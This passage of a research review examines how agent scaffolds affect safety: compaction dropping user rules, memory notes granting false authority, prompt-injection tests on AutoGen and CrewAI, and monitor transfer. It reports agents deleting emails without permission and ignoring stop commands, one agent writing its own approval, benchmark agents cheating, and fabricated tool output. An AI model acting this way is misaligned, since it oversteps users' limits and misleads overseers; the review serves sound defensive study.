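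With pinning, violations were 0% for all seven models in the main experiment. The restored rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. A prompt that labelled outside content as untrusted, a common defence against malicious instructions, did not restore the missing rule, and violations were 43% with it, compared with 40% without any defence.

Pinning a rule could also prevent violations by making agents refuse too much, so Chen tested seven permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit. Agents with a pinned rule wrongly refused 1% of them, and agents with the rule in an uncompacted history refused 10%. Both completed the rest, so pinning did not reduce useful work in this test. The remedy also worked when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 unrelated ones.

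Pinning requires a rule that the scaffold can identify and quote, such as "Ask before sending anything outside the company." It doesn't work for an expectation that the user never puts into one sentence but that becomes clear from several corrections to the writer's drafts. Chen leaves such implicit constraints out of the study. The scaffold also has to update the pinned copy when the user changes an instruction. If the user later tells the team that it may write to this supplier freely and the pinned copy stays the same, the sender will receive two conflicting instructions after the next compaction. If compaction removes the newer one, the sender will keep asking for permission the user has already given.

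## Does the loss of instructions appear in long tasks and real use?

Chen's runs were short, and the summaries had a tight word limit. Evidence on longer tasks and everyday use comes from one widely reported accident, larger experiments and records of real sessions.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an AI agent had deleted emails without permission. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to," but it deleted hundreds of emails. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run safely on a test inbox for weeks.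 Yue said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction.

The evidence for this cause is Yue's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue and lists a single news report. None of these accounts reproduces the agent's summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. Yue also left open another possible cause, which is that Yue may have missed a "be proactive" instruction when deleting them from the agent's files before the accident.

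Compaction probably doesn't fully explain the deletions, because the agent continued after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop, which the earlier compaction could not have removed. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue tried two wordings of the command before killing the processes by hand, and that commenters said OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". The accounts don't establish whether the model read the commands in time.

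Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the case into an experiment. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and nearly the same instruction. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold summarized it with the prompt that OpenClaw uses. A script then told the agent to carry on, without approving any deletion. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times:

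| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. The sessions in the last two rows of the table start from the same summaries and mailboxes, so repeating the instruction caused the drop from 30 to 13. The cause of the rise from 0 to 30 is less clear, because no session continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, and an agent that has finished reviewing an inbox might start deleting anyway.

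The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it. It also shows that an agent won't always follow an instruction that has been restored. In one of the 13 sessions, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email.

### How many instructions survive a summary?

The same team built ConPACT, a larger test of what they call side constraints. These are user instructions about how to work that apply for the rest of a session. They include standing constraints, such as drafting emails but never sending them, and preferences, such as using metric units. The researchers placed each of 15 constraints in the first user message of 50 long histories, which gives 750 trials for each compaction method in each of three settings. A language model then judged whether the compacted text still contained the constraint:

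| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the five newest turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
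| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average of these figures is 17%, the result Wang and colleagues emphasize. It depends heavily on which methods they chose. The first six rows average 6%, and the two for GPT-5.4-mini average 50%. (The GPT-5.4-mini tests used longer histories, of 220,000 tokens, and at most 300 trials each.)

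The section for the user's constraints in OpenClaw's prompt helped in tool use and research but not in chat. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first conversation may have looked irrelevant by the end.

Summaries also lost more constraints when the constraints appeared early or the history was long. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use setting, summaries kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. In the same setting, they kept about 90% of constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long. The summaries hardly grew with the history, so a longer history had to fit into roughly the same space.

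A long history can weaken an instruction even without compaction. For six of the constraints, Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b respond freely, with tools available, and counted how often it complied:

| What the model received | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 73.4% |
| Compacted history | 31.8% |
| Compacted history with the constraint added at the end | 99.7% |

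The model ignored the constraint in about a quarter of responses even when the history still contained it. In Chen's much shorter histories, every model obeyed every rule. Resending the full history, the default in AutoGen and LangGraph, therefore doesn't ensure the model follows the user's rule.

Chen's remedy, pinning, requires the scaffold to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do this. The model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the scaffold adds after every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the setting, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

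Telling the summarizer to preserve every constraint was less effective. In the chat setting, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. The separate list did worst on rules about actions, such as the email team's rule, and missed about 12% of them.

### What survives in real coding sessions

Real sessions show much less loss. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 user sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the history was compacted at least once. A language model found 269 constraints that users had given before compaction, and 81% of them were still in the next summary. A second model, judging more strictly, put the figure at 75.5%.

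Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch. The email team's rule is an instruction about how to work, a category that includes pausing for the user's review.

The 81% and ConPACT's 17% can both be right, because the two studies measured different things:

- **Models:** Small open models wrote most of ConPACT's summaries. The models in the real sessions were whichever ones the users had chosen in Claude Code.
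- **Types of constraint:** Feature requirements made up over a third of the real constraints, and ConPACT has nothing equivalent. For the two categories closest to side constraints, real summaries kept about 64%, not 81%.
- **Position:** ConPACT puts the constraint at the very start, before about 100,000 tokens of other material. Real users give instructions throughout a session.
- **Judging:** Salle and colleagues accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while ConPACT's judge required a stated instruction.

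ConPACT's artificial histories are not the only reason for its low figure. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, using the records of the coding agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, although GPT-5.4-mini was not part of that test. No study has run both sets of constraints through the same models, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

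### Why task scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on long tasks. They used one scaffold throughout, the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and varied how and when it compacted the history. They tested four models on three benchmarks: PaperBench, where the agent reproduces a research paper; ProgramBench, where it rebuilds an existing program; and PostTrainBench, where it trains a small language model.

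The researchers tested compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, each did so at most twice. Even so, scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have windows of about a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a window of similar size but compacted too rarely for the test to be informative. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

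The five compaction methods were ordinary summarization by the same model, clearing old tool results, saving the full history to a file, removing the model's earlier reasoning, and having a smaller model write the summary. None of the other four improved on ordinary summarization. Summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 left Claude Opus 4.6's PaperBench score about the same but reduced GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. A developer who tests a smaller summarizer with one agent model can't assume it will work with another.

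The summaries lost rules even when the scores held steady. In ProgramBench, the agent may run the original program but not read its code. Three rules in the first message forbid copying the original, using the internet and submitting anything but an original implementation. OpenCode's summarization prompt explicitly requests constraints that should persist, but the summaries often omitted these:

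| Model | Rules dropped per summary, of 3 | Summaries that dropped all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Across the models, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Part of this rise may be because the two GPT models compact more often than Claude and so contribute most of the later summaries. Losses also grew with repeated compaction in Chen's tests.

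After compaction, an agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, run the original program again and compare the outputs. It can't relearn from those files that the internet is off limits. But the benchmark's score depends on whether the finished program passes its tests, so an agent that broke a rule can score as well as one that followed it. Most of what compaction removes can therefore be recovered or doesn't show up in the score.

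### Did the lost rules lead to cheating?

Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it starts. Their appendix supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6. It gives the time of the first violation in each run that broke a ProgramBench rule:

| First violation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
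| Before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After a summary with the rule | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After a summary without the rule | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The GPT models' violations mostly came after the rule had disappeared from the summary, as one would expect if the agents had forgotten it. However, these models drop most rules at almost every compaction, so nearly any late violation would follow a summary without the rule. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries kept only about 9% of the rules, yet three of its nine classified violations followed a summary that still contained the rule. That is the opposite of what one would expect if forgetting caused the violations, but nine runs are too few to establish a pattern.

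For a more direct comparison, each rule was tracked from one compaction to the next to see whether the agent broke it. Agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and retained rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 retained ones (19%). Both differences suggest that compaction does harm, but either could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28).

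These results are consistent with Chen's. Every one of Chen's runs ended with a request that the rule forbade, so losing the rule could always lead to a violation. An agent rebuilding a program may never need the internet, and half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never came up again. Chen's 30% applies when a forbidden request arrives after compaction. Predicting the violation rate in everyday use also requires knowing how often such requests arrive.

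For the email team, that depends on how many threads include outsiders. If one thread in 20 does, the rule against emailing outsiders matters in 5% of runs. Given Chen's 62-point rise in violations of that rule, compaction would add about 3 percentage points to the violation rate across all runs. A test made up entirely of threads with outsiders would show the full 62-point rise.

### Memory between sessions

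Many agents also save information for later sessions. At the end of a conversation, a model writes short notes about the user and the task, and the scaffold supplies the relevant ones when a new session begins. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw keeps such notes in a file called `MEMORY.md`, whose contents effectively survive compaction. Yue's instruction was only in the chat until after the deletions, when the agent added it to the file as a permanent rule.

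Stored notes can also create permissions that the user never gave. Suppose the supplier writes to the email team, "Your boss is happy for you to contact me directly." If the note reads only "The user allows direct emails to the supplier," the sender in the next session cannot tell that the claim came from the supplier. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse, meaning that the memory keeps a claim but loses the limits on how the agent may use it.

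Their benchmark has 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one it comes from the user and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorize the action, such as a tool result or a suggestion by the assistant. The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. One set came from LangMem, but the researchers adapted the instructions to a common format and did not run the library itself.

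Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, but a single case in 350 conversations was enough for a combination to count, so the average rate is more informative. Across all combinations, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims became notes that implied too much authority, 8.2% became notes that kept the limits, and 74.0% never entered memory. With LangMem's instructions, the rate of collapse ranged from 3.7% with GPT-5.5 to 29.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

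To measure the effect on actions, Zhan and colleagues gave the models prepared notes and a task that depended on them:

| What the note contained | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim and its source, with the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

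With the claim alone, the models acted about equally often whether or not the user had authorized the action. Naming the source in words helped only a little. A separate label stating what the note could authorize helped much more, although GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorized actions when it had the label without the source.

In a test that ran from conversation to action, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes, later acted on them, and took an unauthorized action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). When another model added the labels automatically, Gemini took no unauthorized actions and completed 140 authorized tasks, up from 139. Other models may have a lower rate of unauthorized actions, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average rate of authority collapse.

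Labels can't help if a statement was never saved to memory. Across the 49 combinations, only 61.5% of the claims that users made themselves became notes. If the email team's user gives the rule about outside addresses on Monday and relies on memory to keep it, the sender may start on Tuesday without it, even if Monday's session was too short to need compaction.

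## Do the same agents behave more safely in one framework than in another?

Each framework comes with its own defaults, prompts and way of organizing agents, so a comparison of whole frameworks measures the combined effect of all three. Two studies tested attacks on similar teams of agents in AutoGen and CrewAI, with conflicting results about which framework is safer.

### Thirteen attacks on a university's agents

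Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built a student information service with seven agents, once in AutoGen and once in CrewAI. One agent received the user's requests and passed them to specialists in areas such as registration and finance. The agents could query a database of invented students, search the web and run code. The 13 attack scenarios included attempts to extract the agents' instructions, reach a private network and misuse the database. Each scenario ran once with each of five models in each framework, which makes 130 cases:

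| Model | Attacks rejected in AutoGen, of 13 | Attacks rejected in CrewAI, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 |
| All five | 34 of 65 (52.3%) | 20 of 65 (30.8%) |

Newer models have replaced all five, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The 21.5 percentage point gap between the frameworks is more interesting.

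A simple test of two proportions gives p = 0.013, but it wrongly treats the 65 cases in each framework as independent, when the same 13 attacks recur with every model. Matching the cases by model and attack is more informative. The outcome differed between the frameworks in 14 of the 65 pairs, and in all 14 the attack succeeded only in CrewAI. If each of those pairs had been equally likely to go either way, all 14 would go the same way about once in 8,000 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference with these particular models and attacks.

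The gap is less certain to appear with other models. Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for 10 of the 14 differing pairs, and without them the gap shrinks to 10 points (46% versus 36%). All five models did better in AutoGen, but with so few models that gives only p = 0.06. Each case ran once, so the study also can't show how often a repeat would have ended differently.

### What counts as a rejection

Grok 2 sometimes responded to an attack by inventing the output of an action it never took, rather than carrying out the attack or refusing it. Nguyen and Husain call this hallucinated compliance. In one CrewAI attack, it was told to fetch a page from an internal address that didn't exist, and it made up the page. In another, it was told to search files for secrets, and it returned an encoded string that decoded to "Hello world!"

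Such a case is hard to score because the attack failed to leak any data, but the model didn't decline either. Nguyen and Husain discuss the behaviour as a possible form of defence, but count both cases as successful attacks. Counting them as rejections would raise CrewAI's rate to 33.8% and reduce the gap to 18.5 points. In a third attack, Grok 2 actually wrote and ran the harmful code, which failed only because the test system wasn't on the right cloud service. A scorer who reads only the agent's final message could easily confuse the two behaviours.

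Rejections also include runs in which the agents made no progress towards the attacker's goal, such as those where Nova Pro looped or passed a request from agent to agent. A team that gets stuck more easily would therefore look safer. Nguyen and Husain checked that ordinary questions worked in both versions, but they didn't measure how often each version completed harmless tasks.

### Peers or a manager

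The two versions also organized their agents differently. In AutoGen, an agent hands the conversation to another agent, which takes control and receives the full history. Specialists can also hand the conversation to one another. In CrewAI, a central manager keeps control, gives each specialist a subtask and combines the answers.

Nguyen and Husain suggest three reasons why handoffs might be safer: each handoff gives the model another chance to refuse, the specialist reads the user's original words instead of the manager's version, and an attacker has to persuade several agents, not only the manager. The second reason would matter to the email team even without an attacker. If a manager tells the sender only to "send this reply to the supplier", the sender never sees the user's rule about outside addresses, even though nobody has shortened the history.

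The experiment did not test any of these reasons separately. It also does not show the effect of a default, because the researchers chose handoffs for one version and a manager for the other, and AutoGen supports both. LangGraph would allow a cleaner test, because a developer could build both arrangements as graphs and keep the model, prompts and tools the same.

Nguyen and Husain also worded 11 of the 13 attack scenarios differently for each framework, to suit how its agents pass on work, and in one scenario the two versions addressed different agents. In the two scenarios with identical wording, the models rejected 5 of 10 attacks in AutoGen and 3 of 10 in CrewAI. That gap is about as large as the overall one, so the differences in wording may not be the main cause, but ten cases per framework are too few to tell.

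A comparison is confounded when several things change together, because a difference in results can't be attributed to any one of them. This was also the case when Lu and colleagues compared TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen.

### Two other comparisons of AutoGen and CrewAI

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the two frameworks in May 2025. The team built a three-agent investment assistant in each framework, gave both versions the same instructions, models and tools, and tried nine attacks. It judged most of the weaknesses "largely framework-agnostic" and blamed them on insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools.

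Unit 42's findings don't contradict Nguyen and Husain's. Unit 42 showed that attacks adapted to each framework can succeed in both, but it published no success rates, so its work doesn't show that they succeed equally often. Nguyen and Husain's later results are consistent with this, since each of the 13 attacks worked against at least one model in AutoGen and at least one in CrewAI.

A larger test does point the other way. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, ran 300 attacks on teams of four agents and gave each model a safety score, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. They tested several ways of organizing the agents. The averages below, calculated from their scores, cover the seven models that ran in both frameworks, and then the same models without Llama-3.1-8B:

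| How the agents work together | AutoGen | CrewAI | AutoGen without Llama | CrewAI without Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central manager | 31.1 | 37.1 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| Fixed order | 20.2 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Handoffs between peers | 25.9 | No equivalent | 27.7 | No equivalent |

Nguyen and Husain compared handoffs in AutoGen with a manager in CrewAI. In the same comparison here, CrewAI scores 11 points higher, or 3 points higher without Llama. Llama scored 76.9 and 91.5 in CrewAI but no more than 32.3 in AutoGen, largely because it refused more often in CrewAI. Without Llama, the two central managers score almost the same.

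Within AutoGen, the score is 11 points higher when a central manager directs the agents than when they act in a fixed order. How a developer organizes the agents may therefore matter as much as the choice of framework. Even this comparison changes more than one setting, because AutoGen's ready-made manager, Magentic-One, also makes a plan and tracks progress.

Kavathekar and colleagues attribute CrewAI's higher scores to assigning tasks to agents in advance, while Nguyen and Husain attribute its lower rate to the way its manager assigns tasks. Each explanation fits the data from its own study, but neither group tested its explanation.

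Differences in scoring may also contribute to the disagreement. *TAMAS* separates refusals from failed attempts. When GPT-4o worked under AutoGen's manager and met malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, it refused in 2% of cases, attempted the attack but failed in 90%, and carried it out in 8%. Nguyen and Husain count an attempt as a successful attack if an outside safeguard blocks it, but as a rejection if the agent makes no progress. Under their rules, the 90% could count as either successful attacks or rejections, depending on why the attempts failed.

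### A citation that compares something else

Nguyen and Husain support their case against central managers by citing attack success rates from *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025): 73.5% for "centralized orchestration" and 62.6% for distributed approaches. The figures are right, but the study does not compare a manager with a group of peers.

Gasmi and colleagues compare two ways of connecting an agent to its tools. With function calling, the agent's own program holds the tool definitions and runs the tools. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tools run on a separate server that the agent contacts through a standard interface. They say their study does not cover newer designs in which agents deal directly with one another, so it can't show whether the email team would be safer with a manager.

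The ranking of the two designs also depends on the attacks:

| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The software around the model | 88.0% | 57% |
| The model itself | 59% | 68.3% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.6% |

The overall rates are almost exactly the averages of the two rows above them, so they give both kinds of attack equal weight. If fewer than about 23% of attacks were aimed at the software, MCP would have the higher overall rate. An organization that mainly worries about malicious text in emails could draw the opposite conclusion from the same data.

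### When the prompts and tools are the same

*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controlled more of the differences by running six models in LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara with the same system prompt, tools and requests, and connecting every framework through a common adapter. The LangChain agent was LangGraph's `create_react_agent`. About a third of the 580 scenarios included a problem such as a tool error, a partial result or a malicious instruction.

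Each model's overall score differed by only 1.1 to 3.7 points between the frameworks. This suggests that much of the gap in other comparisons comes from prompts, tools and team design, which developers can choose.

However, the test barely exercised the default settings, because a typical scenario needed about two rounds of tool calls, far too few to reach a limit of 25 steps or fill a modern context window. The score also required the right tool calls and a correct answer, so it measures failure more than harm. Some gaps between frameworks were larger than the averages show. On email tasks, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86.0 in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain, although this is the largest of many such gaps and may partly be due to chance. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, whose platform was one of the three tested.

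The results differ for coding agents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same model on identical project files containing a malicious setup step. The model detected the step in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and in 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, another coding agent. The difference is too large to be chance, and since the model and files were the same, the scaffold caused it. The paper attributes Claude Code's result to a check it makes before running a command. However, Copilot CLI did better on a variant of the attack, which the paper attributes to its security-oriented prompt.

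The safety ranking of models can also change with the scaffold. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold and found that switching scaffolds could change the same model's attack success rate more than fourfold. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in one scaffold, and MiniMax M3 was the safest in two others.

### Carrying a monitor from one framework to another

A monitor that watches for signs of trouble depends on those signs having the same meaning wherever it runs. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, checked this for coding agents. They analysed 64,380 attempts to fix real software bugs, made by 126 combinations of model and framework. For each combination with enough data, they compared the runs that fixed the bug with those that didn't:

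| Signal | Combinations where a lower value went with success | Combinations where a higher value went with success |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that produced an error | 47 | 48 |
| Share of steps spent on testing | 29 | 55 |
| Number of steps | 111 | 4 |
| Backtracking (alternating between the same patterns of action) | 102 | 8 |

Despite the near-even split on errors, the relationship between errors and success seems to vary between combinations, which differed by more than random variation within each would explain. Ma and colleagues suggest that an agent built to edit, test and edit again produces errors as part of steady progress, while errors in a long exploration are more often a sign that the agent is lost.

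Suppose a monitor stops any run in which more than 20% of the steps produce an error. In the framework where its developer tuned it, the monitor stops 30 of 100 runs, of which 24 would have failed and 6 would have succeeded. In a second framework, the same rule also stops 30 runs, but only 9 of them would have failed and 21 would have succeeded.

Defaults can cause a similar problem even if errors mean the same thing in both frameworks. If one framework retries failed calls in code and the other passes each error to the model, a monitor that reads the message history will count fewer errors in the first, no matter how often the tools fail.

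Run length and backtracking are more reliable signs, but their thresholds don't transfer between combinations. When Ma and colleagues grouped the combinations by behaviour, the typical run took 10 steps in one group and 44 in another. An alarm set at 30 steps would seldom go off in the first group and would interrupt most runs in the second.

Changing the model may also require a new threshold. Framework explained 64% of the variation in the run-length signal, compared with 10% for model family. For the error signal, framework labels explained no more than randomly shuffled labels could have. The study is observational, and the combinations solved different sets of bugs, so some of the reversals may reflect task difficulty.

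Ma and colleagues measured whether agents fixed bugs, not whether they did harm. An agent can break a standing constraint in a short run with no errors or backtracking, as the sender would if it wrote to the supplier on its first attempt. To catch this, a monitor has to check the action itself. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agent teams, two defences that checked each action cut the success of a single compromised agent by 60 points on a coding task, but they gave no measurable protection against agents that worked together to cause harm.

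## How large is the effect beside the choice of model and benchmark?

Whole frameworks differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what the scaffold contributes. Its effect is easier to see when the same models answer the same questions with and without it. Gringras (2026) did this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using six models, four safety benchmarks and four ways of calling the model to produce 62,808 answers. Gringras analysed 60,112 of these after excluding faulty records, including 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini. Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data, and the paper lists later departures from that plan.

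### Four benchmarks and three scaffolds

The benchmarks consist of single questions, not tasks that an agent carries out:

| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | The correct option about people in a short passage, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't say |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true option, not a common misconception |
| Sycophancy | 500 | The option that resists the opinion the user has expressed |
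| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and refusing harmful ones |

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy set are multiple-choice, so a program can read off the chosen option. A language model judged the answers to XSTest and OR-Bench.

In a direct call, the model receives the question and answers it once. Gringras compared this with three scaffolds written for the study.

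ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is a loop with one agent. The model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text. The model called a tool in 24% of the runs with usable logs. In the rest, the loop ended after one reply, so ReAct differed from a direct call only in its prompt.

The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, which checks the first agent's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first agent may then revise its answer once. Both agents use the same model.

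Map-reduce uses one call to break a question into sub-questions, a separate worker call to answer each one, and a final call, the reducer, to combine the answers. Each worker receives only its own sub-question, while the reducer receives the original question along with the answers.

### Small on average

| How the model was called | Safe answers | Difference from direct calls, in points | 95% confidence interval |
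|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a study may find no significant difference when it has too little data. For an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin in advance, here 2 percentage points either way, and the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie inside it. The intervals were −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 points for the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences were also statistically significant, because there were enough answers to detect even a difference of less than one point.

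The averages look less reassuring when the benchmarks are separated. These are the changes in points, counting only questions with a scored answer in both conditions:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (equivalent) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (equivalent) | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (equivalent) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 (equivalent) | +6.7 |

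Only four of the 12 results passed the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold's average is close to zero because a large loss on BBQ cancels gains on other benchmarks, and a different mix would have given a different average.

The loss on BBQ is mostly a loss of accuracy. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. The critic probably pushed the models towards "unknown" even where the passage was clear. A needless "unknown" counts as unsafe here, although it expresses no bias against anyone.

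A second experiment supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions in them. Neutral instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. A strong instruction to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and the share of "unknown" answers to questions with a clear answer rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. On TruthfulQA, a strong instruction to look for misconceptions raised accuracy in all six models, by up to 18.7 points. The wording of a scaffold's built-in prompts can therefore matter more than the number of calls it makes.

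### The missing answer options

Map-reduce lost the most on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which are both multiple-choice. To find out why, Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. About half of the original questions came with answer options. The splitting call and the reducer received these options, but only 8 of 423 worker prompts contained anything that looked like one.

The code gave each worker a sub-question that the model had just written, without the answer options. Suppose a BBQ passage mentions a grandfather and a grandson outside a phone shop, and the question is which of them is bad with technology. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right option is "unknown". A worker that receives only "Who is more likely to struggle with a phone?" may name the grandfather, and the reducer then receives a confident wrong answer. With DeepSeek V3.2, biased answers to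 such questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

Gringras then wrote a variant that added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and tested it on 100 questions from each of the two benchmarks. The bottom row is calculated from the other five:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
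| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0% |
| All five | 85.4% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 60% |

A small change to the worker prompts removed more than half of the apparent loss of safety. The figures for individual models are less certain. For GPT-5.2, the confidence interval for the share of the loss recovered runs from 4% to 67%. The added note may also have improved safety by itself.

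Turning multiple-choice questions into open ones can't by itself explain why map-reduce scored lower. When Gringras put the same questions to five models in both formats, the open versions scored higher, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. The BBQ gap was 16.2 points in an earlier post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, before later corrections. The comparison is imperfect, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the open ones. Map-reduce also differs from a purely open format. Its workers answered without the options, but its reducer still had to pick one, partly on the basis of what they wrote. In the post, Gringras drew the stronger conclusion that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding", because losing the options turns a multiple-choice question into an open one. The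 current version of the paper treats a shared mechanism as a hypothesis.

Two scaffolds that are both called "map-reduce" can produce very different results. In a small pilot on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a LangChain version whose workers also saw the original question lost 4. If a paper reported only "a map-reduce scaffold", readers couldn't tell which version it used.

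The same kind of omission happened again when Gringras tested CrewAI, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The code that loaded the BBQ questions left out the answer options, so no model chose "unknown", and the frameworks seemed to make every model far more biased. Gringras found the mistake by reading the prompts. Both times, the program ran without an error and produced believable scores, as it would with a hidden default.

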